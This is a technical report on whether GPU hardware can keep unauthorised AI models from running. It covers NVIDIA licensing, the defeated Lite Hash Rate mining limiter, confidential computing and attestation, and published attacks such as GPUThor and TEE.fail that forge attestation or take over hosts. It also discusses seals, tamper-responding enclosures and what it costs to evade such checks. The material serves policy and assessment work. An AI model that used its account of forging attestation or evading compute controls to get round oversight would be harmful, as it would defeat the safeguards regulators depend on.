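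Some products that need a licence lack this protection, and NVIDIA relies on the contract alone. One example is a physical GPU running ordinary office applications. In these cases, NVIDIA's status command reports the product as licensed even if the machine has never obtained a licence, so an auditor can't use that status to confirm that it has one.

The licence server authorises a machine to use the software, regardless of what the machine then runs. A hospital's licensed virtual machine can load a forbidden model as easily as one that summarises patient notes. Customers without a valid licence also get a full day before CUDA stops. This grace period helps the vendor collect fees without interrupting anyone's work, but many harmful uses of a model would take less than a day. Proposals for on-chip licences would put a similar check in the hardware.

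### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

Unlike these restrictions, NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate (LHR) limiter depended on recognising what the GPU was calculating. The company introduced it in 2021, when rising prices for the cryptocurrency Ethereum had led miners to buy so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to get them.

Ethereum miners earned money by calculating hashes, roughly in proportion to how many their cards could calculate per second. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the drivers for the new RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February 2021, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the card's hash rate by around 50%. NVIDIA announced a separate line of processors for miners at the same time.

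Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, points out that Nvidia had a further motive. The mining processors sold for higher prices, and miners who bought them instead of gaming cards couldn't flood the second-hand market with gaming cards when mining collapsed.

Smith also explains that Ethereum mining was easy to spot because it consists almost entirely of reads from random places in memory, limited by how fast the memory can respond. Games and most other calculations don't behave like that. His publication hadn't seen the limiter slow anything except Ethereum mining on an RTX 3060.

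NVIDIA first told PC Gamer that nobody could hack the software to remove the mining limiter, then revised this to say that "end users" couldn't remove it. NVIDIA attributed this to a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. It didn't publish how the handshake worked.

NVIDIA caused the first failure itself in March 2021, within three weeks of the launch, when it released a driver for software developers that contained internal testing code and removed the limit in some configurations. The cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine NVIDIA signature. As Smith explains, it also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it after NVIDIA withdrew it. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux. Some other checks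 also still worked, including one that measured the width of the card's connection to the rest of the computer. At the time, an RTX 3060 without the limit could earn a miner about $5 a day.

In May 2021 NVIDIA began shipping cards with a stronger version of the limiter. *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, an NVIDIA blog post by Wuebbling, announced that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have the limiter and carry an LHR label to inform buyers. According to Smith, the BIOS on the new cards required a minimum driver version, which stopped owners from reinstalling drivers without the limiter. Cards that people had already bought kept their full speed.

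Miners then worked on their own software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that the mining program NBMiner recovered up to 70% of a card's full speed. Another, T-Rex, used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency. Criminals took advantage of the demand with malware disguised as an unlocking tool. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced a program that fully removed the limit on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Two newer cards had a third version of the limiter, but twelve days later NiceHash had recovered 90% of their speed as well, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

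Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. In October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had removed the limiter in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes. The report relied on one owner's measurements, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed the change by mining a similar currency with the old and new drivers.

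The measurements below are in millions of hashes per second.

| Card | What removed the limit | With the limit | Without it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | NVIDIA's developer driver, March 2021 | 25 | 45 to 50 | Notebookcheck |
| RTX 3080 Ti | NiceHash's program, May 2022 | 77 | 108 to 110 | Tom's Hardware |
| RTX 3080 Ti | NVIDIA's driver 522.25, October 2022 | 75 | over 103 | PC Gamer |

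The limited RTX 3080 Ti was already running at about 70% of its full speed in both tests, well above the 50% NVIDIA intended, most likely because mining programs had recovered part of the lost speed.

### The stolen certificates

In February 2022, after partial workarounds for the mining limiter had appeared but before NiceHash's full one, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and stole a large amount of internal data. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the group threatened to publish a way round the limiter unless NVIDIA met its demands, but apparently hadn't done so by the time police made arrests.

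The group did publish two certificates, with their secret keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because it made exceptions for older certificates. Within days, criminals were using them to sign malware to make it appear to come from NVIDIA. The victims didn't need to own an NVIDIA card. A signature proves only that the signer had the key, so Windows could not distinguish the criminals' signatures from NVIDIA's own.

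These certificates identified NVIDIA to Windows. The GPU uses different keys to check its own firmware, so the theft didn't let people load arbitrary firmware. A leaked firmware key would be much worse for a check on models, because anyone who had it could sign firmware that left the check out, and every GPU that trusted the key would accept it. Microsoft can update Windows to reject a certificate, but a GPU vendor has fewer options if the public key is fixed in the silicon, and an owner who wants the unauthorised firmware won't install an update that blocks it.

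### From mining to models

The limiter shows that software on the card can recognise a workload and slow it without disrupting other work, at least for a while. Miners took more than 14 months to remove the limit completely, and many earned less from each card in the meantime. The limiter may have been worth the effort for a company that wanted to change who bought its products during a shortage.

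But Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target. It repeated one narrow calculation, which every miner had to perform exactly because the network would reject any other result. Miners could change how their programs used the GPU, but not what the programs calculated. People who run AI models have more freedom. They can quantise the weights, process several requests at once or split the model across two cards, and still get useful text. Each change alters the chip's pattern of work.

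The limiter also only had to detect mining, not tell one miner's work from another's. Generating text with a large language model means reading almost all of its weights from memory for every token. A chip might recognise that pattern, but the pattern wouldn't identify the model. Slowing down every AI model would also hurt gamers, because many games use a small AI model to sharpen the picture. NVIDIA advertised that feature in the same blog post that announced the limiter.

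A slowdown also matters less to someone using a model than to a miner. Halving the hash rate halved a miner's income while the electricity bill stayed much the same, which could turn a profit into a loss. A criminal whose chatbot writes 20 words a second instead of 40 still gets his phishing email in a few seconds. To have any real effect, the GPU would have to refuse the work entirely, which would make its mistakes more serious. A false alarm from the mining limiter would have slowed a game, but one from a check on models could shut down a hospital's system.

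NVIDIA could switch the limiter off at any time, and did so twice, first by accident and then on purpose. It had a commercial reason to slow mining and apparently dropped the limiter once that reason had gone. A government that relied on a similar limit would need to test each new driver itself, since the release notes for driver 522.25 didn't mention that the limiter had been switched off.

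## Confidential computing and attestation

The owner of an RTX 3060 had to test a driver to find out whether it still contained NVIDIA's mining limiter. Some of NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs provide better evidence, because they can attest to the firmware and settings they are running. This attestation is part of confidential computing, the strongest security feature that NVIDIA sells with its GPUs. NVIDIA designed the feature to protect customers from a machine's operator, so it is good at keeping a model's weights from unauthorised machines but much less useful for preventing a machine from running an unauthorised model.

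Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it, and the server's administrator can then read it. NVIDIA's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* presents a remedy, which is to process the data in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. NVIDIA introduced this feature with the H100. Hospitals and banks are the obvious customers, but NVIDIA also suggests it for software companies that install a valuable model on a customer's own server and don't want the customer to copy it. The software company is then enforcing its terms on someone else's hardware, as a check on unauthorised models would often have to do.

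According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's design assumes an attacker who controls the host, including its operating system and its hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. This attacker can change the GPU's settings, try to replace its firmware, reassign it to another virtual machine and record everything that passes between the processor and the GPU. The design doesn't cover an attacker who opens the GPU's package and taps the wiring between its cores and its memory. Its designers considered this impractical, so the H100 blocks access to its own memory but doesn't encrypt it. The design also doesn't prevent the host from cutting the power or disconnecting the GPU, so an operator can always end a session, even one it can't see into.

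### A session from start to finish

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 to summarise patient notes. The cloud operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it so that the setting takes effect. The GPU then goes through its usual secure boot.

Next, the operator starts a confidential virtual machine for the hospital. Besides the GPU, this requires a host processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never has. The processor also measures the software that the virtual machine starts with.

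In ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can access the GPU's memory and can read and change its control registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by running a program on two H100s, one in each mode. The program read each GPU's 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads.

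| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | the remainder | 99.78% |

The 0.02% came to 1,042 fields. NVIDIA hasn't published what these fields do, and Gu and colleagues called on the company to explain why the host needs them. The researchers didn't show that any of the fields exposes a customer's data. The program only read the registers, so the test also doesn't show which registers the host could still change.

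The driver inside the virtual machine then establishes a shared secret with the GPU through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side combines its own secret number with a value received from the other, and both get the same result. The host can watch the exchange but cannot calculate that result. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from the shared secret, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU and different directions of data transfer.

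A key exchange doesn't prove who is at the other end, so the hospital needs evidence that it is talking to a real H100, not a program on the host imitating one. Each H100 has a unique secret key, fixed in the chip during manufacture, and a chain of five certificates links this key to NVIDIA. A verifier, which can be a program in the virtual machine, checks the chain against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver might supply a false one. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

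The verifier then requests the signed report and compares its measurements with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver version. A mismatch means that the GPU isn't in an expected state. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. According to Gu and colleagues, the user makes the final decision to put the GPU into its ready state. The check protects the hospital, and a customer who didn't care about the check could presumably declare the GPU ready anyway.

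The weights and kernels reach the GPU only at this stage. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data there and copies it to a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, where the host can see it only in encrypted form. The GPU's copy engine fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region that can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Both sides count the messages, so the check fails if the host resends an old one. When the hospital has finished, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the next customer can use it.

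### What the signed report contains

The GPU's report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also includes the driver and firmware versions, so the verifier can find the right reference values. A remote party can use the report, together with the certificates and the host processor's own report, to answer some questions about the hospital's session.

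| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU, and which one? | The GPU's certificates |
| Which firmware is it running? | The GPU's report |
| Are its security settings correct? | The GPU's report |
| Which software did the virtual machine start with? | The host processor's report |
| Which model is running? | None, unless software in the virtual machine supplies it |
| Who is using the model, and for what? | None |

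The GPU normally signs its report before any model weights are loaded, so the report can't include the model's name or hash. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically happening once, at start-up. The report would still be correct if the hospital's virtual machine loaded a different model an hour later.

Confidential mode adds a check on commands, but it does not check what the commands are for. Gu and colleagues traced how the driver attaches an authentication code to certain commands and how one of the GPU's security processors verifies the code before carrying them out. The part of the driver that launches CUDA kernels is closed source, so they could only infer that similar protection applies there.

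Unlike NVIDIA's signature on firmware, the authentication code depends on a key that the virtual machine and the GPU agreed on minutes earlier. A valid code shows that a command came from this session's virtual machine and that the host didn't tamper with it, but not that anyone else approved it. If the hospital's virtual machine loads stolen weights, its commands will pass the check just as they would with an approved model.

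### Tying a model to a machine

Although the GPU doesn't check models, a developer can use attestation to decide which machines receive its weights. Suppose a company sells a diagnostic model that hospitals run on their own servers. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a key server. It also prepares a virtual machine image, including the program that loads the model, and records the image's measurement.

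The hospital copies the encrypted weights and starts the virtual machine. The processor reports the image's measurement, and the GPU reports its identity, firmware and settings. In NVIDIA's version, its Remote Attestation Service checks the two reports together against reference values. Secrets such as the model's key go to the virtual machine only if the reports pass. If the hospital's administrator has altered the image so that it saves the decrypted weights to disk, the measurement won't match and the key server won't release the key. It also won't release the key to a GPU with confidential mode off.

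This arrangement does well on the four questions for any check. The developer authorises use of the model. The check examines the virtual machine's software and the GPU's firmware and settings. If the check fails, the weights stay encrypted, so the model can't run. The hospital can turn off confidential mode but not the check, because the developer runs the key server.

But the check protects only one developer's weights. The hospital's administrator can shut down the virtual machine, start an ordinary one and run any open-weight model on the same GPU, because open weights don't require a key from a key server. A thief with a decrypted copy of the diagnostic model could run it the same way. NVIDIA could revoke the GPU's certificate, and key servers that check for revocation would then stop releasing weights to it. The GPU could still run other models with confidential computing turned off.

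A party that can withhold something else, such as data, can use measurement to learn more about the model. A health authority might release patient records to a hospital's virtual machine only if its loader hashes the weights and accepts only three approved models. This check is part of a measured image, unlike the one in Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry, so deleting it would change the measurement and the authority would withhold the records. The hospital could still run an unapproved model, but not on those records.

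This works only if nobody can change the loader after the virtual machine has started. The measurement covers the software at launch (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). An image that lets an administrator log in, or that downloads its own updates, could start with an approved loader and replace it within a minute.

Somebody also has to read the software before approving its measurement, because the measurement is a hash and doesn't show what the program does. Every security patch changes the measurement and so needs a new approval. If the developer later withdraws approval from a hospital, a virtual machine that already has the key can keep using the model until it restarts, unless its software is written to recheck the approval.

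### Which products have it

When Gu and colleagues studied the H100, NVIDIA's software could attach only one confidential GPU to a virtual machine, which isn't enough for the largest models. NVIDIA later added a mode that gives a single virtual machine all eight H100 or H200 GPUs in a server, along with the four switches that connect them. Attestation covers the switches too. But data on the NVLink connections between the GPUs remains unencrypted, so the hospital has to rely on nobody tapping them.

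Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink as well, but software support lagged behind the hardware. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed only single-GPU support for the B200, a Blackwell datacentre GPU, but by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid were testing eight B200s in confidential mode. Blackwell can also avoid the bounce buffer if the processor, the GPU and any switch between them support a newer standard for encrypted connections. Verma and Drean (2026) report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that software support for that standard, for example in Linux, was still incomplete in June 2026.

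VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin's NVL72 system protects a whole rack by encrypting every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA describes the rack as "now in full production". Both claims come from NVIDIA's announcements, whereas outside researchers have measured confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell.

| Product | Largest confidential group | NVLink encryption |
|---|---|---|
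| H100, H200 | 8 GPUs | No |
| B200, B300 | 8 GPUs | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 1 GPU | Not applicable |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Yes |

Smaller machines mostly lack confidential computing, even when they have a Blackwell chip. The table in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* includes the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, a professional graphics card, but not the workstation edition or any GeForce gaming card. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms that the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, doesn't support it either. A developer who releases weights only to attested GPUs therefore excludes hobbyists, and a government couldn't get attestation reports from gaming cards.

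AMD makes host processors used in NVIDIA's system. Its SEV-TIO extension lets a confidential virtual machine admit a trusted device and give it direct access to private memory. Intel's counterpart is TDX Connect. Gu and colleagues explain that both rely on industry standards for identifying the device and encrypting its traffic, so accelerators from AMD or any other company could use them. Researchers have explored confidential computing on other kinds of AI accelerator, where they often have more freedom to change the hardware than on NVIDIA's GPUs. A server can have an AMD processor that supports confidential virtual machines and an accelerator that doesn't support confidential computing, so a buyer should ask for evidence about the accelerator itself.

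### The cost in speed

Operators are more likely to leave confidential mode on if it doesn't slow their work, but published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than half. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues tested the H100 at ETH Zurich in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports tests of it with two other language models. The other figures come from companies with an interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs all its customers' models in confidential mode, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs.

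| Measured by | GPU | Work | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Running models | 4–8% less output |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | Running models | 17.7% and 21.1% less output |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Running a model | 1.0–7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running models, tuned software | About 1–3% less output |
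| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running a model, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Verma and Drean | B300, H200 | Running models | From about 1% to over 100% more time per token |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training | 10–13% slower |
| Verma and Drean | B300, H200 | Training | 18–32% slower |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 throughput results in its own table lose 2% or less.

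How much confidential mode slows a model depends mostly on the software running it. Calculations inside the GPU run at normal speed because the data there is already decrypted. The delays arise when data or commands pass between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds to submit one kernel in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra 12 microseconds or so add up because a program may submit well over a hundred kernels for every step of text generation.

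A small test program imitated one such step with about 181 submissions, and it took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. Recording the whole sequence on the GPU in advance, so that a single command could start it, reduced this to 1.04 times. Real software usually falls in between. With vLLM, a popular program for running language models, confidential mode cut a B200's output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

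A program normally prepares the next step while the GPU sends back the latest token, but in confidential mode this transfer can also hold up the whole program. Having a separate worker wait for the transfer removes most of the delay. With this and other changes to SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown on a single GPU in most tests. Loading a model also takes longer in confidential mode. In their tests, transfer rates ranged from 3.5 to about 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode, so 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 10 to 29 seconds to load instead of about two.

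The slowdown in training is harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean measured an extra delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each exchange between Blackwell GPUs but found almost the same delay on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt those links. They suspect the delay is a fixed set-up time in NVIDIA's closed firmware. If they are right, faster encryption hardware won't remove it, though NVIDIA might be able to reduce it with new firmware.

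Speed is no longer a strong reason to leave confidential mode off for a company that only runs models and is willing to tune its software. For a company that trains models, or uses standard software without tuning it, confidential mode still raises the bill noticeably.

### Leaving the mode off, and hiding behind it

Whoever controls the host chooses whether the GPU runs in confidential or ordinary mode. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models from the same disks on the same GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential setting and the type of virtual machine. The models ran in both modes, usually faster in ordinary mode. Attestation would reveal the choice to a remote party, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own server has no reason to send anyone an attestation report.

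NVIDIA could conceivably make a GPU that worked only in confidential mode. Every user would then need a suitable processor and a confidential virtual machine, but the GPU would still run any weights the virtual machine sent.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for an operator to enforce rules on tenants. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a GPU in this mode gives the server's remote-management controller only anonymous information about the card's health. The mode also disables the port that engineers use for debugging and the counters that measure how a program uses the chip, because these could reveal what a customer is doing. A development setting turns the counters back on while keeping the encryption. On a production machine, a cloud operator whose contract forbids a certain model can't read the tenant's weights or study its kernels to check whether the tenant is complying.

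Some information does leak. Gu and colleagues found that the headers of messages between the driver and the GPU's control processor remain readable, and that the host can sometimes infer the command type from them. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than small ones. These clues mostly concern the driver's routine tasks, and an operator would struggle to identify a model from them. Gu and colleagues also reported them to NVIDIA as weaknesses, so an operator shouldn't base an inspection system on them.

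The operator could instead require attestation for the rental. It would accept only virtual machines with an agreed image, whose loader checks the model's hash. The operator could then confirm that the check was present without seeing any patient notes. Like a fixed menu of models, this would prevent tenants from bringing their own software.

### What an assessor should ask to see

A brochure that mentions confidential computing shows that a product line can support it. To judge a particular server or fleet, an assessor needs evidence from the machines in use:

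- **The exact configuration.** NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives the supported combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and mode. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that support changes quickly, so last year's purchase documents aren't enough.
- **Fresh reports from the processor and every GPU.** The assessor should supply a random number for the reports to include, so that nobody can reuse an old one, and should verify them independently of the operator. On an eight-GPU Hopper server, the switches need to be covered too. The settings should show production mode, with the development setting off.
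- **The software behind the measurement.** This means the source code of the virtual machine's image and a way to rebuild it and get the same measurement. The assessor should look for a check on the model's hash, and for any login or update mechanism that could change the loader after launch.
- **The key server's rules and records.** They should show which measurements it accepts, who can add one and which machines have received keys.
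- **A refusal.** The operator should alter the image slightly and start it, then try again with the approved image and confidential mode off. The key server should withhold the key both times.

The assessor should then ask the operator to start an ordinary virtual machine on the same server and load a different model. If that model runs, the operator needs another control to keep unauthorised models off the GPU, because the key server only protects the developer's weights.

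## When the attacker owns the hardware

An operator could pass an assessor's check of every software setting and then take the server apart. The protection a control offers depends on the attacker, and one that keeps out a thief in another country may do nothing against a technician who replaces the server's memory.

### From the intruder to the owner

A remote intruder can reach the chip only through software and loses access when someone notices. Another tenant on a cloud server starts with more access, because the provider already lets them run their own programs there, sometimes on the same GPU. Datacentre staff can open the machine, but they have limited time, work around colleagues and could lose their jobs. Someone who owns a card at home has none of these limits. They can keep it offline for a year and ruin several others while learning how to get past its protections.

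It also matters whether the attacker minds being caught. In *Part II* of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish covert adversaries from overt ones. A company that has promised a regulator not to train certain models would have to cheat covertly. A thief who runs stolen weights at home expects no inspection, so he wouldn't worry about breaking a seal.

A "Yes" in the table means the vendor claims to protect its firmware or a tenant's data from that attacker. It doesn't mean the feature keeps unauthorised models off the GPU, since an owner can leave confidential mode off.

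| Protection | Remote intruder | Another tenant | Datacentre staff | Owner with time and tools | Exclusion or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed GPU firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Users' kernels and weights need no signature |
| Error-correcting GPU memory | Partly | Partly | No | No | Not a complete defence by itself |
| Confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP) | Yes | Yes | Software attacks only | Software attacks only | Physical attacks on the connection to memory |
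| Confidential mode on an H100 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the package closed | Yes, with the package closed | Opening the chip package; cutting the power |
| Encrypted link between processor and GPU (Blackwell) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protects only data on the link |

The firmware row depends on a general statement by Nertney and Mandakolathur that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". Petrie and Aarne warn, however, that a physical attack during start-up can make some devices accept unsigned firmware unless the designers have added specific protection.

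The rows on confidential computing concern attackers outside the virtual machine. Encryption doesn't stop an intruder who steals the hospital's own login, because that login gives them the hospital's access.

### What researchers have broken

Someone can attack GPU memory without touching the GPU. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, showed that a program on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card could change bits in memory that it had no permission to write to. The researchers used this to make AI models less accurate. NVIDIA recommended error correction, which repairs one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detects two. Error correction stopped GPUHammer and the attacks that followed it, including some that could otherwise take over the host computer.

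Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that a user without administrator rights could take over the host through an A6000, even with error correction on. The attacker becomes an administrator and can disable any model check that runs on the host. Memory faults can also alter an approved model after it has passed a hash check, although random damage falls far short of turning it into a different model.

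The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the takeover works on four workstation cards with error correction on. Lin and colleagues caused faults on all four, but tested error correction only on the A6000, because the cloud provider didn't let them turn it on for the other three. They found no faults on the cards they tested that use HBM, the type of memory in large datacentre accelerators. So the danger is greatest on shared workstations and in clouds that rent out workstation cards.

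According to a summary by OSG (2026), a US network that pools computers for research, NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. NVIDIA says this can block or substantially limit the takeover. "Limit" is the safer word, since Lin and colleagues succeeded once with the IOMMU on. That attack depended on a rare kind of fault, and they found one on their card. They also found 26 other faults that they could use only with the IOMMU off.

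An alert operator would also have a good chance of noticing the attack. With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until someone reset it.

AMD's cards may have a similar problem, but the evidence is limited. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) lists Radeon product families that use GDDR6, the type of memory in the affected NVIDIA cards, but the Toronto team demonstrated its attacks only on NVIDIA hardware.

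Trusted execution has a different weakness in that its attestations can be faked. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the secret key that an Intel processor's attestation reports depend on, then sign a false report for any machine. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and so passed the check while running GPU work with no protection. They didn't need to break the GPU, because the software they tested didn't confirm that the processor and the GPU were in the same machine.

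Forged attestation reports undermine the arrangement in which a developer's key server sends a model's key only to attested hospital servers. If the key server accepted any genuine Intel processor, a dishonest administrator could use a forged report to get the key, decrypt the weights and copy them.

Earlier research had put the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time required at about 15 minutes, presumably excluding the months of research.

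Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and says that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. They advise customers to make sure they trust their cloud, though customers buy confidential computing to avoid relying on that trust.

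| Shown by | Hardware affected | Access needed | Approximate cost | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | NVIDIA A6000 | Permission to run a program on the GPU | No special equipment | Turn on error correction |
| Lin and colleagues | NVIDIA A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Permission to run a program on the GPU | Four days' preparation and two minutes' work on the A6000 | Add host isolation and monitoring; a driver update isn't a full fix |
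| Chuang and colleagues | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 server processors | Physical access and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |

### Seals, enclosures and inspectors

The oldest defence is a seal that shows whether someone has opened the case. Nuclear inspectors and electricity companies have used seals for decades. The seals are cheap, and most of the cost comes from sending people to check them. A skilled attacker can sometimes open a simple seal and restore it, so inspectors need designs that are hard to copy and a record of what each seal looked like when they fitted it.

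A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the device with sensors and erases its keys if someone breaks in. Banks already keep their most important keys in small, specialised computers protected this way. For AI accelerators, Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that would permanently disable the chip before an attacker could reach its keys or checks. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying how a developer uses its chips, but want a tamper-responding one for promises about future use, because an adversary acting openly could otherwise break the seal and then break the promise.

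The technology is much less mature for accelerators than for banks. A large accelerator gives off around a kilowatt of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure, and technicians need a way to repair the server. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the tolerable increase in cost is 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires it and 20% with high-level support. On a $30,000 accelerator, that would be $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000 respectively. O'Gara and colleagues think the protection may have to withstand attackers with the resources of a state, and call for more research on how to achieve this.

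Designers can also derive a chip's secret key from small, accidental differences in its silicon. The chip recreates the key each time it starts, so an attacker who examines it with the power off finds no stored copy. Some smaller commercial chips already work this way. The circuit takes up little space, but the manufacturer has to include it in the design, so it can't help with GPUs already sold. This method also doesn't protect the key while the chip is using it. Chuang and colleagues obtained Intel's key by observing a processor as it signed a report, which better key storage would not have prevented.

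Inspection can make up for some of these weaknesses, especially in a large datacentre. Suppose an operator has tampered with 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, and an inspector who always recognises tampering examines 50 at random. The chance that all 50 are untouched is about 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 0.5%, so the inspector will almost certainly find at least one altered chip. If the operator has tampered with only 100 chips, the chance of finding one falls to about 40%, and the inspector would have to examine about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. If only one chip has been altered, the inspector can't reliably find it without examining nearly all 10,000.

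### One chip or every chip

Some flaws compromise every chip of a given model. The unfixable flaw in the Nintendo Switch's start-up code did this, and a leaked firmware-signing key would too. Once someone publishes such a flaw, other attackers can exploit it with little effort. Vendors try to make these flaws harder to find. NVIDIA began encrypting its GPU firmware with the T4 so that attackers couldn't easily search it for vulnerabilities, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). But encryption also makes it harder for independent researchers to find and report flaws.

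Other attacks must be repeated on each chip. If every GPU has its own secret key, opening one doesn't reveal the key in another. But TEE.fail shows that separate keys aren't enough, because an attacker can use one extracted key to sign false reports for any number of machines. A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only listed processors in buildings it trusts, as some services have begun to do.

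An example with illustrative figures shows the effect on cost. Assume that a future GPU has a check on models inside a tamper-resistant package, and that an accelerator costs $30,000 and a gaming card $2,000. Defeating the check takes $1,000 in parts and ten hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, and one attempt in ten ruins the chip.

| | One gaming card | One accelerator | 10,000 accelerators |
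|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips | $2,000 | $30,000 | $300 million |
| Parts and labour | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20 million |
| Expected loss from ruined chips | $200 | $3,000 | $30 million |
| Total cost of the attack | $2,200 | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Share of the chips' price | 110% | 17% | 17% |
| Working hours | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |

The attack costs more than the gaming card is worth, so most hobbyists would look for an older card without the check. For accelerators, the attack adds 17% to the price, assuming the cost per chip is the same for one chip as for 10,000. A company willing to spend $300 million on chips might well spend another $50 million to use them freely. It would probably pay less per chip, because it could reuse its tools and its staff would improve with practice.

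The 100,000 hours of work are a bigger problem for the cluster's owner. They would occupy about 50 people for a year, any of whom might talk, and leave thousands of altered chips for an inspector to find. A flaw that software could exploit on every chip would remove most of this difficulty, because no one would have to open the chip packages. If the flaw cost $5 million to discover, that would be $500 per chip, or less than 2% of the chip's price.

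### Deterrence and false confidence

People who favour imperfect tamper resistance are usually thinking of large clusters. A developer with 100,000 accelerators can't easily alter them in secret. Petrie and Aarne therefore require only that a seal make it impossible to tamper with a large number of devices undetected. A regulator could tolerate losing a few chips, since so few can't train a frontier model.

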